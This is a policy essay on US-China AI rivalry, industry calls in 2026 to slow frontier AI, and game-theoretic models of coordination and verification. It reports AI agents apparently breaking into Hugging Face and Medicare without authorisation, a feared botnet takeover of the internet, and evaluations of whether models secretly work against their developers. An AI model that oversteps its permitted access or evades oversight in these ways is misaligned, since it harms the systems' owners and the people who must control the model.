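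A state that held back might then have to accept its rival's demands on trade or territory without a war. No government could easily reverse this mistake, and a promise from the rival would offer little reassurance unless someone could check that the rival was keeping it. Trump summarized this view after Shenzhen when he said "whoever wins SI wins." Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because they provide the best defence against other countries' models.

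A government can accept this argument even if it thinks AI is dangerous. Suppose it believes that if both countries race, there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that destroys both, and a 20% chance that its rival gains lasting dominance. If it slowed down alone, the risk of catastrophe would fall only to 8%, because the rival would keep going, and the chance of the rival's dominance would rise to 60%. Slowing down would lower the first risk by 2 percentage points and raise the second by 40, so it makes sense only if the government considers the catastrophe more than 20 times as bad as being dominated.

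Some people would consider human extinction much more than 20 times as bad, especially if they count future generations, but a defence ministry whose main duty is to prevent domination might not. More evidence of danger would not necessarily change its mind, because the government's choice depends on how much danger its own restraint would remove, which can be small even when the total is large. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were 30%, and slowing down unilaterally reduced it to 28%, the government would face the same trade-off.

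In this way, rivals could fully understand the danger and still race, as the economist James Miller feared in 2013. This possibility is a more serious problem for the prediction that progress will bring agreement than disbelief in the danger would be.

### Objections to the security argument

A country gains no advantage from a system it can't control. Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people. If he is right, the first country to build such a system would lose along with everyone else, and the sentence about nuclear war in the Shenzhen declaration would apply to AI too.

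Supporters of the race can reply that AI will be useful to armies and companies long before it reaches that point. A government might therefore plan to race until the systems become too dangerous and then stop. It would have to recognise the danger in time, and Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests suggests that this will be hard. It would also have to give up the race when it seems closest to winning, after years of describing victory as essential. The objection is strongest against racing to superintelligence and weaker against, for example, building better tools for finding software flaws.

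Another objection is that talk of a race can produce one. A Chinese official who hears that whoever wins the AI race wins everything has a reason to spend more on AI, whatever China had planned before. Americans can then cite the new spending as proof that they were right. Both sides have grounds for suspicion, so softer language would not end the competition. But the numbers in the example above depend on the assumption that the rival would continue whatever the government did. If one side's restraint made the other less afraid and persuaded it to slow down too, the risk of catastrophe might fall from 10% to well below 8%, without the same increase in the rival's chance of dominance.

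The two governments may also want different things from AI. According to Vesti.bg, Beijing promotes AI as a way to make industry more productive, and supports companies such as Huawei and the AI laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot. American leaders talk more often about winning. If China mainly wants more productive industry, the United States could be racing towards superintelligence against a country that is not trying to build it.

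This possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, but it is not very reassuring. A general model that runs factories well may also be good at hacking, and China's military has an interest in faster decisions that doesn't depend on superintelligence. American planners can't be sure what China's leaders want, and those leaders could change their minds if the technology became more promising. Beijing's current aims would justify testing its willingness to cooperate, but not assuming it.

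### Chips and copied models

The United States tries to stay ahead partly by limiting China's supply of advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train and run frontier models. Bessent said in November that the best chip Chinese customers could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. On 16 November, the Commerce Department also tightened the rules on overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without importing chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

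Export controls could, in principle, make caution easier, because a country with a long lead can slow down to work on safety and still be ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead rests on the same reasoning. But the American government has not offered to use its lead in this way. Bessent's position is that "we must stay ahead", and someone who thinks the rival must never come closer would not consider any lead long enough to slow down.

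The lead is also hard to measure. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind, but Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind private ones. Chip controls may have kept the gap between models from being even smaller, but they have evidently not stretched it to years.

The restrictions have also given China a reason to do without American chips. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own supply. China might have wanted independence from American suppliers anyway, but each new restriction gives it more reason to seek it.

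Beijing objected to the new rule three days before Trump and Xi discussed cooperation on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China was unusually well placed to retaliate, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. America's allies do not fully support its approach either. El Balad reports that the foreign minister of the Netherlands, home to the chip equipment maker ASML, opposed an American bill that would further restrict sales of such equipment to China.

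The two countries also argue about the copying of AI models. In a method called distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a better one, which gives it some of the better model's abilities at much lower cost. Developers can also steal the model itself. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. One government's accusation isn't proof, but companies are also worried, and Amodei has called for measures to stop Chinese developers from training competing systems on American models' outputs.

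If the accusation is true, it weakens the case for speed. Each improvement by an American company would also help its Chinese rivals, perhaps within months, so racing would make both sides more capable without changing the gap between them much. A government worried about China would then do better to make American models harder to steal before making them more capable. Anthropic has said it can't provide the strongest protection alone, and a slower pace would give companies and security agencies more time to build it.

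### How rivalry affects belief

Amodei's call for a slowdown shows how easily a warning about AI can look like an attempt to hold back a rival. In the same proposal, he wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on chip exports to China. Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. News organisations described Beijing's reply differently. Xinhua presented it as a response to calls for slower development, while ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented it as a response to the request for curbs on China.

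A Chinese reader could reasonably doubt Amodei's motives without knowing anything about AI. An American executive might want to restrain China whether or not AI was dangerous, so his warning is weak evidence of the danger, though he could still be right. His warning would have persuaded more people in Beijing if he had made it separately from a policy that would hurt them.

China and the United States could each distrust a different kind of slowdown. If both countries froze AI at its present level, the United States would keep its lead, so Beijing could see the freeze as a trap. Washington could suspect that a request for only American companies to slow down serves Chinese interests, since China could then catch up.

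Rivalry also affects which evidence people notice. On 20 November Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. He had probably forgotten, or did not count, the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, which involved OpenAI's agents. He may have been thinking only of attacks that people launch deliberately. But anyone relying on his account would conclude that the danger comes from China and the remedy is faster American development. The July break-in supports nearly the opposite conclusion, because the threat came from a frontier American laboratory.

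Agreement between rivals can be unusually persuasive for the same reason. Vesti.bg reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could endanger critical infrastructure. Someone who suspects American companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to advertise their products cannot explain Chen's warning that way. But Chen also said AI could threaten ideological stability, and Americans who want AI controlled do not usually have protecting the Chinese Communist Party in mind.

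Secrecy makes it harder to judge these claims. An intelligence agency that learned of a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory might be unable to publish the evidence without revealing its sources. If Beijing used the incident channel to report that a model had escaped control, American officials might have excellent evidence of the danger but also a strong reason to keep it confidential, because publishing it could lead Beijing to stop reporting incidents.

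## The calls to slow frontier AI, and what coordination would require

Between July and November 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI, including more than a thousand employees and the heads of several leading companies, publicly called for its development to slow down. By early December, these calls had led to outside evaluators at two companies, a voluntary accord on safety controls and a six-week delay at Anthropic, but no binding limit on the pace of development. Disbelief in the danger only partly explains the lack of a limit, because a company or country that fully believes in the danger can still be worse off if it slows down alone.

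### What the employees and executives asked for

Employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their main concern was the use of AI to build better AI.

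OpenAI supported the letter in similarly conditional terms, saying in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sam Altman went further the next day, telling people on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development. The break-in was too abstract to alarm most voters, but it seems to have affected Altman personally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

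Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) calls for slowing frontier AI now. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now supports a slowdown because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Companies could greatly reduce the risk, he thinks, if they gained even a year or two before models reached critical abilities and used it for safety research.

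His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so.

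Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

Politicians were more divided. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI rules, and that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI models. President Trump rejected a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that industries can regulate themselves and that hasty rules would make the US lose the race with China. Vice President JD Vance told AI companies that if they were building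 Frankenstein, they should stop.

### What the companies promised and did

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, an outside auditor would check it again, and a board committee would oversee all of them.

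None of these four layers limits how quickly a company may build more capable models, which helps explain how Trump could sign the accord two weeks after rejecting a slowdown. The accord also leaves much of the auditing to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

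Anthropic gave METR's staff broad access in October. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will study, for example, whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and that OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

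This falls short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

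ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. That may well be true, since the accord calls only for an independent assessment. But Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. The accord's weaker standard may have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised.

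### The November essays

Alexandr Wang of Meta, a company less prominent in the earlier calls, added his own in an essay of 22 November. He expected AI to start improving itself beyond human abilities. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he urged the industry to put safety first and to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. He opposed any "handover" of society to AI and thought that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", but he did not call for a particular rule.

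Members of Congress responded with more specific demands. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar already had a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a law, rather than a ban or a pause. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. Government bodies or approved auditors would test the models. Evaluators would get access similar to that of employees. Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and a model's safeguards would have to match its abilities. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期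 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that the wait would be about 60 to 90 days, and that regulators could extend it and could also stop a company from training an unsafe model.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and began moving more than a hundred others. It will try its own waiting period of only 14 days, during which it can use a new frontier model for safety research but not to make future models more capable.

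The delay is better evidence of sincerity than another essay would have been. Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says no incident or credible threat forced it. But outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime.

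Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that critics thought the proposed law was too weak. Casar insisted on banning AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Amodei both say they fear losing control of AI, but they disagree about whether anyone can build such systems safely.

### Why agreement on the danger may not produce restraint

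A company that stops is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. Vance's advice to stop would be sensible if a company faced risks only from its own models. A simple game with two developers shows how exposure to each other's models can keep both racing. "Pacing" here means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up, and the illustrative numbers show how good each outcome is for developer A.

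| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

B faces the same payoffs. Both developers prefer pacing together to every other outcome, so this is an assurance game, in which each will restrain itself if it trusts the other to do so. The worst result for either developer is to pace alone, because its rival takes the lead and the danger remains.

Let *p* be the probability that B paces. A expects 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing, so pacing is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 2/3. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will pace, A expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so A races. If B reasons the same way, both race and each gets 2, although both wanted the outcome worth 4.

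Changing the payoffs changes how much trust they need.

| Version of the game | Expected value of pacing | Expected value of racing | Pace if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4*p* | 2 + *p* | 2/3 |
| Safeguards raise the value of pacing alone to 1 | 1 + 3*p* | 2 + *p* | 1/2 |
| Any racing is worse for both sides by 1 | 5*p* − 1 | 1 + *p* | 1/2 |
| Racing against a pacer pays 5 | 4*p* | 2 + 3*p* | Never |
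| Racing against a pacer pays 5, but racing carries a penalty of 2 | 4*p* | 3*p* | Any value |

Safeguards for a developer that paces alone could include protection against theft of its models, or a right to resume as soon as a rival breaks the agreement. They help because the developer loses less if it wrongly trusts a rival to pace. With these safeguards, A would now choose to pace if there were a 60% chance that B would too.

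Agreement on the danger also helps. If both sides come to see racing by anyone as worse than they had thought, the required probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Greater fear lowers it further, but not to zero. People who expect progress to bring restraint are therefore partly right, because stronger evidence reduces how much trust developers need but does not remove the need for it.

If the payoff for racing against a pacer is 5, A does better by racing whatever B does, so even complete trust that B will pace gives A no reason to pace too. In July, Axios saw this prisoner's dilemma among the companies. It might apply if a short lead could become permanent, as some supporters of the race with China believe. Unless the payoffs change, only enforcement can help. A penalty of 2 for racing would make pacing A's better choice whatever B did.

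Trust is also harder to establish among more than two developers. Five of the accord's six signatories build frontier models. If each of a company's four rivals were 90% likely to pace, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would do so would be about 66%. That is just below the 2/3 needed if a single racer could spoil the result.

It is unclear how the companies rank racing against slowing down together. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause that included China would remove only the first. He evidently prefers joint pacing to a race, but he may prefer a race to a joint pause, in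 which case trusting his rivals would not persuade him to pause.

### How much of what coordination needs already exists

Developers need a definition of pacing before anyone can tell who is cheating. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability may be developed. A limit on capability closely targets what people fear, but Anthropic has found that tests of dangerous abilities can give ambiguous results. A limit on the computing power used in training is easier to measure. However, METR found that Anthropic's progress had not sped up because of more computing power, so such a limit could fail to slow the acceleration that worries Amodei.

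His waiting period would be easier to observe than either. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, even if training took no time. But it would not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and a company could save up its improvements for one large step. None of these limits had become law by early December.

Verification has advanced further inside companies than between countries. An evaluator with broad access could check whether Anthropic's researchers used a new model during its 14-day wait. This would be harder at OpenAI, where evaluators can't talk freely to staff. Written reports alone are easier to manipulate. Mowshowitz worries that a company could satisfy a legal duty to assess risks without saying anything useful, and notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another for its own use.

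Conditional commitments let a company promise restraint without having to fall behind its competitors. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and commit not to go faster. The company could exceed that limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Anthropic's current policy contains a similar condition.

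These conditions only work if a neutral party judges whether they have been met, since any company can call its rivals less cautious. Companies could start with small steps that each of them can check before taking the next. Anthropic's evaluators were a step of this kind, and OpenAI followed with a weaker version. Amodei's two waiting periods follow a similar logic, since Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

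Competition law is an obstacle to larger steps. It generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because this leaves customers with higher prices or worse products, and a joint delay of better AI models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. No exemption exists, and Senator Josh Hawley has rejected the idea of one. Congress could avoid the problem by setting a limit itself, since companies would then not have to agree on one among themselves.

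The suspicion behind competition law is reasonable. The Week quotes a National Review editorial arguing that regulation would benefit Amodei and Altman by entrenching their companies "as virtual utilities". A shared limit could protect the leaders if it stopped smaller rivals from catching up. It would benefit them less if it applied only to frontier models and let other developers keep improving theirs.

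No one can yet enforce a limit on the pace of frontier AI. The accord has no penalties, and Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training is not law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin expects Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump. Wiblin thinks an override would be hard at today's levels of concern, at least without weakening the rules until they are not especially useful.

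Common knowledge has grown most among the people who build AI. An employee who privately wanted a slowdown in June could see more than a thousand colleagues and competitors call for one in July, and know that they had seen each other's names. The executives' exchange in September also built common knowledge among the companies. But everyone also saw OpenAI offer less access than Altman had promised, which gives other companies a reason to trust the next promise less.

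Public statements between the United States and China have mostly revealed distrust. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cited the timing of Anthropic's share sale as a reason to doubt the company's talk of a pause. Dialogue between the two governments could create some common knowledge, but so far neither has said it would slow down if the other did.

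### Treaties and verification

AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has a more ambitious plan for the two governments. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, it proposes an international effort to control the pace of frontier AI development as part of a wider set of policies. The plan puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group has since suggested that it may be better to start with American rules.

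The United States could seek an international agreement before limiting its own companies, or limit them first. Seeking an agreement first avoids the risk of slowing down alone, but it means asking China to accept limits that the United States has never imposed on its own companies. American rules could come sooner and would give regulators practice at defining and checking a limit. They would also show whether China would race ahead, as some fear, and a government with a comfortable lead could take that risk for a while. A sensible compromise would be to have American limits tighten automatically if China adopted similar ones.

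Keep the Future Human, a website that argues against building superintelligence, proposes that companies operating in the United States register every training run that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations (FLOP). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had a similar rule for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the proposal, makers of AI hardware would also have to meet special requirements for tightly connected clusters of chips that can perform 10¹⁸ calculations a second.

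A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take about 116 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Inspectors who tracked all such clusters could therefore notice most runs large enough to require registration before they finished. A developer could try to avoid detection by splitting the work among many smaller clusters, but moving data between them would slow the run. The larger difficulty is that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so officials would have to keep lowering the threshold.

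Imperfect verification can be enough to deter cheating. In the version of the game where racing against a pacer has a payoff of 5, let *q* be the probability that inspectors catch a cheater early enough for the other side to resume racing, which reduces the cheater's payoff to 2. The expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*. This is less than the 4 from pacing together if inspectors catch more than a third of attempts in time. If undetected cheating had a payoff of 10, perhaps because it brought lasting dominance, they would have to catch more than three quarters. A treaty is therefore easier to keep while a few months of secret work would bring only a small advantage.

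Nobody has shown that inspectors could reach either figure for AI. IFP, an American think tank, has made recommendations that, like the employees' letter, concern preparation. Washington would use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures, and countries with national AI institutes would build the technical capacity together.

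Experts at RAND have given reasons for doubt in response to a 2025 paper by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes the paper. Schmidt and his co-authors argued that no country could build superintelligence alone, because its rivals would disable the project through cyberattacks or sabotage. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In the terms of the game, sabotage penalizes racing without requiring a treaty or trust.

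The RAND experts called the paper's assumptions optimistic. Cloud computing lets a developer spread its work over many places, so a rival may have no single building to destroy. They added that countries struggled to learn how far their adversaries' nuclear weapons programs had advanced, and software is easier to hide. Hidden work is a problem for treaties too, although invited inspectors can see more than spies can. The victim of sabotage may also treat it as an act of war.

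Even a treaty that worked would give its enforcers a great deal of power. Officials who can block a training run can also favour one company or punish another. This concern is realistic, since the US government has already told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute about military uses. Amodei wants regulators to act only under clear procedures, which would help if courts could enforce them. The states that controlled the chips could decide which other countries may have powerful AI, and a safety treaty might make poorer countries' dependence permanent. The treaty could give those countries a vote and guaranteed access to existing models, though this would slow negotiations.

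These objections apply to particular designs for coordination more than to coordination in general. An uncontrolled race may also end with a few companies or governments holding enormous power, and with no one required to follow a procedure.

### Can people coordinate without agreeing on the risk?

The developers in the assurance game can have different reasons for preferring to pace. One may fear extinction, while the other wants to spend less on chips. They can coordinate if both would rather pace together than race and each knows this about the other. The White House accord is a small example. Trump, who had called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax, signed the same list of controls as executives who had issued such warnings.

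Rivalry with China could justify stronger measures. Wiblin thinks that China may be stealing the weights of American models, that nobody in Congress likes this, and that a law could require companies to stop the theft before they train more powerful models. Senators who don't fear rogue AI could vote for such a law. It would in effect be a conditional pause, possibly a long one, since RAND considers the strongest level of protection currently unattainable. Wiblin also sees signs of broad support for protecting whistleblowers and for reporting incidents to Congress.

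Personal ambition might also motivate leaders to slow AI. Alberto describes Trump refusing to slow down, and Altman responding that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

Overlapping reasons for a limit are less helpful in deciding how strict it should be and when to lift it. A senator who voted to protect American models from China would be satisfied once the weights were secure. Someone who fears losing control of AI would want to wait until researchers could show that the next model was safe, and might have no other argument to persuade the senator. Companies and governments also give up more the longer a limit lasts. Companies can accept a six-week delay, or a 90-day wait that also binds their rivals, for many different reasons. For the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, companies and governments would have to keep giving up money and advantage after their other reasons no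 longer applied. They are unlikely to do that unless they believe in the danger themselves.
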